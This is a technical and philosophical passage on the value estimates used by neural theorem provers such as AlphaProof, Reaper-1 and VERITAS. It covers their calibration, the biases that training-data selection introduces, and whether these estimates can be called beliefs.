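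Suppose half of a critic's goals are in number theory and half in combinatorics, and it gives 0.5 to all of them. The prover proves 70% of the number theory goals and 30% of the combinatorics goals. The critic is calibrated, since half of all the goals are proved. But suppose a trader can buy or sell shares in each goal at the critic's price, and a share pays 1 if the goal is proved. A trader who buys one share of every number theory goal and sells one of every combinatorics goal makes an average profit of 0.2 per goal. If c is 1 for number theory goals and −1 for combinatorics goals, adding 0.2 × c to the critic's outputs changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, and the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

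The same repair works for any test with a score of β. Adding βc to the output changes the average squared error L to

L − 2β² + β² × (average of c²) ≤ L − β².

Any profitable test is therefore also a way to reduce the loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show when minimising the loss is enough to make a network multicalibrated.

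The tests are neural networks with k units each. If the critic has n units, a network with n + k + 2 units can compute the repaired output. Suppose the critic's loss is within ε of the lowest that any network with n units can achieve, and that k + 2 extra units would reduce that lowest loss by at most α. Then the repair can reduce the critic's loss by at most α + ε, so β² ≤ α + ε, and the critic is multicalibrated with γ = √(α + ε).

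The extra units may help more than this at some sizes. But the lowest loss starts at 1 or less and never falls below 0, so among sizes spaced k + 2 apart it can drop by more than α at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 such series of sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α values of n are exceptions. With k = 1,000 and α = ε = 0.005, the tolerance is 0.1 and there are at most 200,400 exceptions. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the maximum to about 20 million. A developer who picks a size at random from a much larger range will probably avoid the exceptions, and a suitable penalty on size in the loss removes the problem.

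The theorem requires a flexible class of models, but it does not require the network to be able to represent the true frequencies, which would be a much stronger assumption. With a simpler method such as logistic regression, the model with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to log loss, which makes it relevant to critic networks like the ones in GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search. The result does not cover the tautology network's modified log loss, described earlier, because predicting the true probabilities does not minimize that loss in expectation.

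Its main weakness as an account of real critics is that it assumes training nearly reaches the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent does this, but they consider it more plausible when a network sees each example only once, since the training loss is then a reasonable estimate of the loss on new examples. GPT-f's developers, by contrast, retrained on the same theorems over several rounds and struggled with overfitting. In 2023 Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured how multicalibrated large networks are.

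### Why this is weaker than inexploitability

Multicalibration limits the average profit per goal, whereas a logical inductor limits total profit. A tolerance of 0.01 would let a test gain 10,000 over a million goals. It would also allow the critic larger average errors on smaller groups, up to 0.1 on a group that makes up a tenth of all goals and any error at all on one that makes up a hundredth. In logical induction, a trader that bets only on a rare kind of sentence can still exploit the market if its gains keep growing.

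The tests also have a fixed size, while logical induction covers every trader that runs in polynomial time. The theorem assumes a fixed distribution of goals, but a logical inductor must handle any sequence that a program can generate efficiently, including one whose character keeps changing.

Traders can also compare the prices of different statements. Suppose a critic estimates how likely statements are to be true, and gives the two statements in a claim-and-negation pair the values 0.7 and 0.5 in half of all pairs, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the other half. Statements rated 0.7 are true 70% of the time, and those rated 0.3 are true 30% of the time. The statements rated 0.5 are therefore true 30% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, which averages to 50%. The critic is perfectly calibrated, but its values add up to 1.2 in half the pairs and 0.8 in the rest. A trader who sells both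 statements in a pair priced at 1.2 makes a certain profit of 0.2. A multicalibration test takes only one statement and its value as input. It can detect the error only if k units are enough to distinguish the statements rated 0.5 in the first half from those in the second, and it will usually be too small to compute the critic's value for the other statement in the pair.

The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues gives explicit numbers for a network of finite size, whereas the theory of logical inductors provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, as the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out.

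### How AlphaProof chooses its problems

A loss-minimising critic is accurate, at best, on the distribution it trains on. In AlphaProof, a component called the matchmaker determines that distribution. Hubert and colleagues give a weight of 1 to statements with fewer than eight attempts and to those with both successes and failures among their recent attempts. The weight is 0.1 for a statement still unsolved after eight attempts, 0.001 for one with twelve successful proofs in a row, and 0 for one that has been disproved. The search budget also grows with each recent failure.

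This concentrates effort where there is most to learn, but it would distort a critic's estimates of success. Imagine 10,000 goals that look alike to the critic. The prover always proves 8,000 of them, proves 1,000 half the time, and never proves the other 1,000. On a goal chosen at random, it succeeds 85% of the time. If the matchmaker samples goals in proportion to their weights, about 90% of attempts go to the mixed group, and the success rate across all attempts is 46%. A critic trained on those attempts would output 0.46 for every goal, far below the correct estimate of 0.85 for a goal chosen at random.

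A logical inductor could avoid this conflict. If a program can efficiently look up the record of past attempts, a trader can bet on the mixed problems alone, and the market would have to learn a separate price for them. The critic can't distinguish these problems from the others because its input is only the proof state.

Dropping disproved statements creates a different bias if AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs are used to train a network to predict truth, as suggested earlier. Suppose the collection contains equal numbers of true and false statements, and AlphaProof proves each true one twelve times before its weight falls but disproves each false one once. Twelve-thirteenths of the successful attempts would then be proofs, and a network trained on them would learn a base rate of about 92% true instead of 50%. Counting each statement once would remove this bias.

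### Statements that are never settled

No weighting can help with statements that have no label. Two networks that agree on every settled statement would have the same loss, even if one gave 0.1 to every unsettled statement and the other gave 0.9. A network's outputs for unsettled statements depend entirely on how it generalises from the settled ones, which tend to be easier.

A prover's failure to settle a statement may be only weak evidence about whether the statement is true, as AlphaProof's results at the 2024 Olympiad show. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each of the 500 candidate answers to a problem. Hubert and colleagues report that it refuted 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem, but only 7% of those to the sixth. If 499 of the 500 answers to each problem were wrong, about 5 wrong answers to the first problem would survive, and about 464 to the sixth.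 Survival would therefore be fairly good evidence that an answer to the first problem was correct, but almost no evidence for an answer to the sixth.

Logical induction's guarantee that errors average out to zero on a selected sequence also requires answers to arrive in time. If a rule selects the sentences of days 10, 1,000 and 100,000, a program must be able to settle the first in time roughly proportional to 1,000, before the market has to price the next. A statement that a prover keeps attempting without success may never meet this condition. Logical induction still constrains its price through its relations to other sentences, since traders can profit from inconsistent prices even if nobody settles the sentences. A loss with one term for each labelled goal has no term for consistency between estimates.

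The difficulty disappears if the estimate predicts whether the search will succeed. Whether a prover will prove a statement within 16,000 simulations is always settled once it has used them, so a timeout gives a label of 0 rather than a missing label. AlphaProof leaves timeouts out when it trains its value head.

### Predicting results before proof

Logical inductors learn some patterns in which statements are provable long before those statements are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it. A critic that had learned in this way would give high values to provable statements that its prover could not yet prove.

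The tautology network of Amato and colleagues offers a small test because it judges whether a formula is a tautology before any proof search. In one pass through the formula, it represents each letter as a list of numbers, combines the lists for the parts into one for the whole, and converts the result into a probability. It was 99.3% accurate, compared with 97.5% for a network that read each formula as a plain sequence of symbols and about 74% for always answering "not a tautology".

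The network's errors suggest that it mostly learned to recognize familiar forms. Only 418 of the 10,000 randomly generated formulas were tautologies, so Amato and colleagues added 3,000 more by filling in standard patterns such as "A or not A". A random fifth of the data should contain about 84 randomly generated tautologies and 600 built from patterns. The network missed 12 of the first kind and 2 of the second, or about 14% and 0.3%.

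The network's predictions could still replace some search. With three simulations per step, the guided prover found proofs for 82% of the test tautologies, while a prover without this guidance found proofs for 63% with ten simulations per step. But all the formulas came from the same generator, with a limit on their depth, so the experiment does not show whether the network would recognise the same patterns in much longer formulas, as a logical inductor eventually must.

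The LeanProgress model predicted proof length exactly in about three quarters of cases, but this shows a narrower kind of anticipation, because the model was tested only on states from successful proofs.

AlphaProof needed less search as its training progressed. Hubert and colleagues tested versions from different stages of training on past Olympiad problems. The final version solved about 30% of them with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more. The network must have learned things that earlier versions had not.

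But much of that knowledge may be in the policy. A policy that immediately proposes the right tactic reduces the need for search, even if the value estimates have not improved. The training settings are some evidence for this explanation, because the value loss has a weight of 0.001 and the policy loss a weight of 1, although the two losses may be on different scales. The results also show that AlphaProof got better at finding proofs, but they do not show that it could predict which statements were provable before finding a proof.

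A more direct test would adapt the earlier suggestion of comparing AlphaProof's values for a statement and its negation, using an early version of the network and only statements still undecided at that stage. There should be plenty of these, since the main phase of training took about 80,000 chip-days and the share of undecided statements fell throughout.

### Three ways to revise an estimate

A prover can change its estimates by updating the network's weights, by searching with the weights fixed, or by training further on a particular problem. Weight updates are closest to a logical inductor's daily revisions, because they persist and affect many statements at once. AlphaProof made about a million of them in its main training phase, each using 4,096 examples.

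A value network may not keep what it learns, because later updates can undo earlier ones. A logical inductor provably learns to price the nth sentence of a sequence correctly by day n, and to keep its price there, if a program can efficiently compute the sequence's limiting prices. No similar result is known for AlphaProof's training. That training does include human-written proofs in every batch and occasionally returns to problems the system has mastered, which probably reduces forgetting.

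During a search, the network's output for a given proof state stays the same. The search revises values in its tree, using new estimates from deeper states to update the states above them. This can quickly change the estimate for the theorem at the root, but what the search finds doesn't affect the estimates for other theorems unless a later training step uses it.

For hard problems, AlphaProof can also train on variants of the target. A language model, working from 791 examples of problems paired with variants, produces simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then makes variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This yields hundreds of thousands of statements for each target. A copy of the main network tries to prove or disprove these statements and trains on the proofs and disproofs it finds. The search budget starts at 125 simulations per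 attempt and doubles after each recent failure.

Of the three methods, this one is most like how a mathematician studies special cases before returning to a conjecture. The network's value estimate for the target can change as it learns from related statements, even while the target remains unproved. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". AlphaProof does so here by working on statements that may help with the target.

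The good results don't show that training on variants is better than more search. Training for 50 chip-days per problem uses 100 times as much computation as 12 chip-hours of search, and 500 chip-days uses 1,000 times as much. At smaller budgets, a 360-fold increase in search, from two chip-minutes to 12 chip-hours, raised the success rate on past Olympiad problems by 10.5 points, or about 4.1 points for each tenfold increase. If the success rate had kept rising at that rate with more search, it would have come close to matching the rate from training on variants.

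| Past Olympiad problems solved | 12 chip-hours | 50 chip-days | 500 chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on variants | – | 53.9% | 58.3% |
| Search alone | 43.7% | about 52% (extrapolated) | about 56% (extrapolated) |

On Putnam competition problems, the same calculation predicts that search alone would solve 48% at 50 chip-days, where training on variants solved 45.5%, and 53% at 500, where training on variants solved 56.1%. The gains from search might well have levelled off before then, as Hubert and colleagues suggest, but only running search alone with the larger budgets would show whether they do.

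### Estimates that guide choices

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and its algorithm makes no decisions. A prover has to decide what to work on, and it learns only the results of the attempts it makes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) covers this situation. In each round, an agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For a prover, an option could be an attempt at one of several theorems, with a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise.

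The theory has two requirements. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, the agent must respond properly to hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the hypothesis's record, the total of rewards minus promises over these tests, falls without limit.

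Suppose a prover expects to succeed on 30% of attempts, and a hypothesis recommends theorems that need induction and promises 0.40. If the tests succeed 35% of the time, the hypothesis's record falls by an average of 0.05 per test, and the prover may keep rejecting it. Now suppose another hypothesis recommends the same theorems but promises only 0.34. Its record would rise, so the prover must eventually raise its own estimate to at least 0.34. To do so without overestimating, it has to choose attempts that succeed at least 34% of the time on average.

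Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computation can meet these requirements for suitable classes of hypotheses. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment and the value of a distant binary digit of π. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it learns to take the digit when the payment is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above 1/2. Like logical induction, the theory applies only in the long run, so an agent may choose badly for an arbitrarily long finite time.

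The requirement to keep testing addresses a problem that multicalibration and logical induction do not. A critic's low estimate can prevent the attempts that would show it is wrong, as could happen with VERITAS and InternLM2.5-StepProver. Under this theory, such provers would have to return repeatedly to the neglected theorems as long as some hypothesis predicted a higher success rate there and that hypothesis's record did not keep falling. AlphaProof comes closer because it reduces the weight of long-unsolved statements, but not to zero.

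The theory fits the choice between whole proof attempts better than the choice between tactics. Under the theory, the agent maximises only the current round's reward, but a useful tactic often earns nothing until several steps later.

The theory also requires much less of an estimate than logical induction does. Each round, the agent estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, and the theory does not define the rewards of the other options. This allows for cases where an option's reward depends on the agent's own decision, such as an option that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent would turn it down. A prover's searches do not normally depend on its decisions in this way. With a fixed seed and budget, a search that nobody runs still has a definite result, and a critic's estimate for it can be right or wrong. A prover could therefore meet both of the theory's requirements while its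 critic gave inaccurate values to most of the theorems the prover did not choose.

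## Whether the estimates deserve to be called beliefs

A prover acts on its value estimates when it spends more of its budget on some proof states than on others. The philosopher Frank Ramsey tied belief to action in "Truth and Probability" (1926), where he loosely described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

Ramsey's example is a walker at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. Let r be the value of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f the cost of crossing the fields to ask. If the walker's degree of belief in the chosen road is p, walking on is worth pr + (1 − p)w, and asking is worth r − f. If the walker is only just willing to ask, the two are equal, and

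p = 1 − f/(r − w).

With r = 100, w = 0 and f = 30, the walker's degree of belief is 0.7. We can calculate this only because we know what the walker wants. With different stakes, the same behaviour would imply a different degree of belief.

Ramsey also had a standard for reasonable degrees of belief. Someone who sees a yellow toadstool and expects it to be unwholesome is following a habit, and the best degree of belief for that habit is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Training a critic with log loss on solved-or-unsolved labels likewise pushes its estimate for a goal towards the proportion of similar goals that the search has proved.

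*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) approaches belief through prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics or its design. We can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he counts anything as a believer if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. He applies the stance to a chess computer that declines to take a knight because it "knows" this would lose a rook. Describing a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, however, predicts nothing we didn't already know.

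A prover is more like the chess computer. Someone who has never seen its selection formula can predict that it will soon neglect the branch where it has to prove "3 is even" and try "3 is odd". On this view, the whole prover holds the beliefs, and a number inside it represents something only through its role in regulating the prover's behaviour.

It is harder to say what the belief is about. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat's state concerns room temperature only because somebody connected it to a heat sensor and a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to one. A device that could detect and respond to temperature in many ways would fit few other roles, so its states would have a more definite meaning. A typical critic resembles the simple thermostat, since its only input is a proof state and its only effect is on the search. If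 a developer connects it to a stronger policy, its outputs stay the same, although they are now too low.

A low value makes the prover work elsewhere, which fits both the belief "I won't find a proof" and the belief "this is false". If the prover could choose to attempt a disproof, the two beliefs would lead to different behaviour, because the second would make it start work on the negation. AlphaProof's training system chooses between proof and disproof at random, so its values don't affect that choice.

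The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that demanding exact definitions destroys useful concepts, and *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. On this view, it makes sense to ask how far an estimate resembles a belief, and in which respects, even though none of this defines belief exactly.

### Four standards and a success critic

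Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the standards for patterns that researchers find in a model's internal activity, but the standards also suit a value estimate, which is easier to study because the designers built an output for it.

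Credences are accurate if they score well under a strictly proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting its actual credence. Critics like GPT-f's are trained with log loss, which is such a rule, so their training rewards accuracy in this sense. The few calibration results for critics are mixed. The same outputs would often be far too low if read as credences that a statement is true.

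Coherence requires the estimates to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to cover logical combinations of claims. For a success critic, only the weaker laws that apply to search success are relevant. The critic accepts any statement as input, including "A and B" and "not A", but these are combinations of statements, not of the events it forecasts. A high value for "not A" is a forecast that the prover will prove the negation, not that it will fail to prove A. No ordinary goal expresses "the prover will prove exactly one of A and B", so the critic has no estimate for it.

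Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works in every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it in language models, where the internal direction that separates true from false statements about cities changes when the statements are worded negatively. A critic meets this requirement almost automatically, because it has one output, which the search uses the same way in algebra and in combinatorics. The network might still compute a value of 0.7 in unrelated ways in the two subjects.

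The use criterion requires the system to rely on the representation as it would on a belief, so it should generally perform better when the representation is more accurate. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Lample and colleagues did something similar when they removed their critic or made it too pessimistic, and the prover found fewer proofs in most of these comparisons.

A success critic therefore does well on use, easily meets the uniformity condition, and has a clear standard of accuracy, which it may not meet. It does worst on coherence. It seems fair to call its output a credence in a thin sense, but only a credence that this prover will find a proof.

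### The same standards for a step count

AlphaProof and Reaper-1 estimate the number of tactics still needed. In Reaper-1, Wang and colleagues divide the possible numbers of tactics into 32 ranges, and the network gives each range a probability. Training uses log loss on proofs that Lean has verified, so the accuracy standard applies, but the forecast is conditional. For example, it may be that the prover will need about seven more tactics if it proves the goal.

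Even as a forecast of length, Reaper-1's estimate is probably too optimistic. Late in training, Wang and colleagues made eight attempts at each theorem and kept at most two of the successful ones, choosing those with the lowest root estimates. Suppose every attempt succeeds and takes either 5 or 15 tactics, with equal probability, and the estimates reflect these lengths. Both kept proofs will then take 5 tactics 96% of the time, although the average attempt takes 10. Selecting proofs this way is sensible for teaching a prover to find short ones, but it doesn't produce accurate forecasts.

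The unit of measurement, the tactic, also changes during training. On the 151 miniF2F problems that three versions of Reaper-1 all solved, the average proof fell from 21.7 tactics before reinforcement learning to 5.2 at the end, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and the median time to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Wang and colleagues think the model got better at finding useful intermediate results, but acknowledge that combining several operations into one tactic makes a proof look shorter without reducing the underlying computation. A rise in value from −22 to −5 doesn't necessarily mean that the theorem has become four times easier, and it doesn't indicate whether the theorem is true.

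Coherence barely constrains estimates of proof length, because the laws of probability don't relate the length of a statement's proof to the length of a proof of its negation. Uniformity is as easy to satisfy as before, at least within one version of the model.

Reaper-1 lost only two problems when its developers switched the estimates off, but the evidence that the search uses the estimates as beliefs is better than that result suggests. When the search chooses between tactics, it favours the one with the lowest predicted cost, whereas among subgoals that all need proofs it favours the one with the highest. It therefore uses the number as information about difficulty and acts on it differently depending on the situation, which is how beliefs usually work. If the number measured only how attractive a state was, the search would favour high values in both cases.

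A predicted step count resembles a belief about how long a proof would be, assuming the prover finds one. It is not a credence that the statement is true, that it is provable or that the search will succeed.

### Separating belief from preference

In reinforcement learning, a value is an expected reward, and the designers choose the rewards. One might therefore object that a value mixes what the system expects with what its designers want. Let p be the chance of finding a proof, N the number of tactics the prover uses whether or not it succeeds, and c the cost of each tactic. Then

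reward of 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise: V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

the same reward with a cost per tactic: V = p − c × E[N].

The first value is a probability, but the second depends on both the chance of success, p, and the average number of tactics, so p can't be recovered from V alone. With c = 0.01, a value of 0.5 fits both a 60% chance of success with an average of 10 tactics and a 90% chance with an average of 40.

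A designer can separate the two by changing the stakes, as one could with Ramsey's walker. Suppose a second value function learns from the same searches with c = 0.02. If the two values are V₁ and V₂, then p = 2V₁ − V₂. V₂ is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, which gives p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 respectively. The searches have to be the same because a prover that adapted to the higher c might give up sooner, which would change p. A simpler solution is to give the network a separate output for failure, as the eleven-bucket critic does.

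Neither method of reading the outputs would work for AlphaProof or Reaper-1 as they stand. Their values estimate −E[N | success], which doesn't contain p, and changing the penalty per tactic would only rescale the estimate. The objection is right about these systems, but it doesn't apply to a critic whose only reward is for finding a proof.

### Predictions about one's own ability

Lample and colleagues describe their critic as estimating the prover's ability to find a proof. That description makes the estimate sound like it is about the prover rather than about mathematics.

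A prediction about oneself can still be a belief. A swimmer who thinks she can probably cross a lake has a belief about herself, and it can be well or badly founded. When the program, seed and budget are fixed, the result of a search is also a mathematical fact.

Ability is evidence about the statement too. Let t be the credence that a statement is true before the search, and v the chance that the search will prove it. A sound prover never proves a false statement, so the probability that the statement is true but the search fails is t − v. The probability of failure is 1 − v. By Bayes' rule,

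P(true | search fails) = (t − v)/(1 − v).

This is below t whenever v is above 0 and t is below 1, so failure always lowers the credence at least slightly. How much depends on v:

| Credence in truth before | Chance of a proof | Credence in truth after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.947 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Failure is strong evidence against a statement only if the prover would probably have proved the statement had it been true. A calibrated success critic provides v for the formula, so its estimate is relevant to whether the statement is true. The estimate is not enough by itself, because t has to come from another source.

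For a second attempt, v must be the chance of success given that the first attempt failed, which may be much lower. If the policy never proposes the lemma that the proof needs, we will learn almost nothing from trying again with a new seed.

Failure on both sides can even raise the credence. Suppose the prover also tries to disprove the statement and has a chance u of succeeding. If neither attempt works,

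P(true | both fail) = (t − v)/(1 − v − u).

Suppose a claim about every natural number has t = 0.5. Even if the claim is true, a proof is hard to find, so v is 0.05. If it is false, there is probably a small counterexample, so u is higher, at 0.4. After both attempts fail, the credence should rise to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. In general, the credence should fall after both attempts fail only if the prover is better at proving such statements when they are true than at disproving them when they are false.

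HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof have no separate estimate of t to update in this way. VERITAS comes closer to having one, since its critic also judges whether the theorem is false as stated.

### Search heuristics

A sceptic might say that a value estimate is no more a belief than the distance estimate in A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. For each place n, A* adds the distance travelled so far, g(n), to an estimate of the distance remaining, h(n), and explores the place with the smallest total first. On a road map, h is often the straight-line distance to the destination, but nobody would conclude that the program believes the roads are straight. Reaper-1's value looks very similar, since it is an estimate of the work remaining in a proof, with the sign reversed.

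Heuristics and beliefs have different standards of success. A* always finds a shortest path if its heuristic h never overestimates the remaining distance. Setting h to 0 everywhere satisfies this condition and makes the search slower, but it would be an absurd belief about distance.

Some of the scores that provers use are heuristics in this pure sense. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a theorem in several equivalent ways before trying to prove it. The system scores each version by the probability that the prover's language model assigns to its text, since estimating the prover's success would take full proof attempts. It passes on the seven most natural-looking versions along with the original. The score would still correctly measure how natural a version looked if that version turned out to be hopeless, whereas a success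 critic would be wrong if it gave high values to a whole class of hopeless statements.

The value function that Li and colleagues trained for *Compile to Compress* is also close to a pure heuristic, because only the differences between its values have meaning. At most, it could express a comparative belief that one choice is more promising than another.

A heuristic can also be a belief. A hiker who takes the path she thinks is shorter is using a belief to guide a search. To find out whether a prover's estimate is more than a heuristic, one could look at what it does besides guide the search.

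The straight-line distance is used only in the search, but some critics have other uses. InternLM2.5-StepProver's developers used theirs to decide which problems to keep working on, and VERITAS uses its forecasts to set budgets. If a prover also used its estimate to choose between proof and disproof, or to decide which lemma was worth stating, the estimate would play more of the role that Dennett describes for the richer thermostat.

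A belief should also respond to evidence. A trained critic that receives only the proof state will give that state the same estimate throughout a search, whatever the search has found. VERITAS's critic receives failed attempts and Lean's error messages, so its estimate can change in response to them. One could test other critics by adding a newly proved lemma to the hypotheses and checking whether the estimate changes in line with the prover's success rate.

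Rewording a theorem gives a test that is harder to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. This is reasonable for a belief about truth but not for a forecast of search success, since a prover based on a language model may do better on familiar wording. If the prover tries many wordings of each theorem, its chance of success should depend less on which one it starts with, and the critic's values for the different wordings should then be closer together.

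One also cannot require the estimates to agree on all equivalent statements. Huang points out that this would be circular, because assigning the probabilities would then require a prover. A fair test would change statements only in ways that a simple program can recognise, such as by renaming variables.

By these tests, the estimates of a critic that reads one proof state and guides one search are only a little more like beliefs than the distance function in A* is. The difference is that the critic has learned to predict an event and can be wrong about it. VERITAS's forecasts are more like beliefs because they draw on more evidence and affect more decisions.

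### Looking for truth inside a prover

A network that outputs the chance of success might still represent truth internally. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans form many true beliefs because true beliefs are useful. A prover might likewise learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because trying to prove a false one wastes time.

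Researchers look for such representations with probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. I know of no probing study that separates truth from difficulty in a theorem prover, though one may exist.

Work on language models shows how easily such a study could mislead. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to distinguish true statements from false ones. Their data contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original data, possibly "true and easy to verify online". The mathematical counterpart would be "true and easy to prove". A prover's own records can't be used to distinguish this from truth, because they mark a statement as true only if the prover proved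 it.

A better test would use theorems that people have proved but the prover can't, together with their negations, none of which should be in the training data. Researchers could train a probe on easy statements and try it on these hard ones. A probe that had learned to detect difficulty would probably call the hard theorems false. The test set would also need true statements worded negatively and false ones worded positively, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by spotting a "not".

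If the probe passed, researchers could alter the network activity it reads so that the probe classified a true statement as false, then see whether the prover became more likely to attempt a disproof. Without that step, they would know that the network contains information about truth, but not that the prover uses it.
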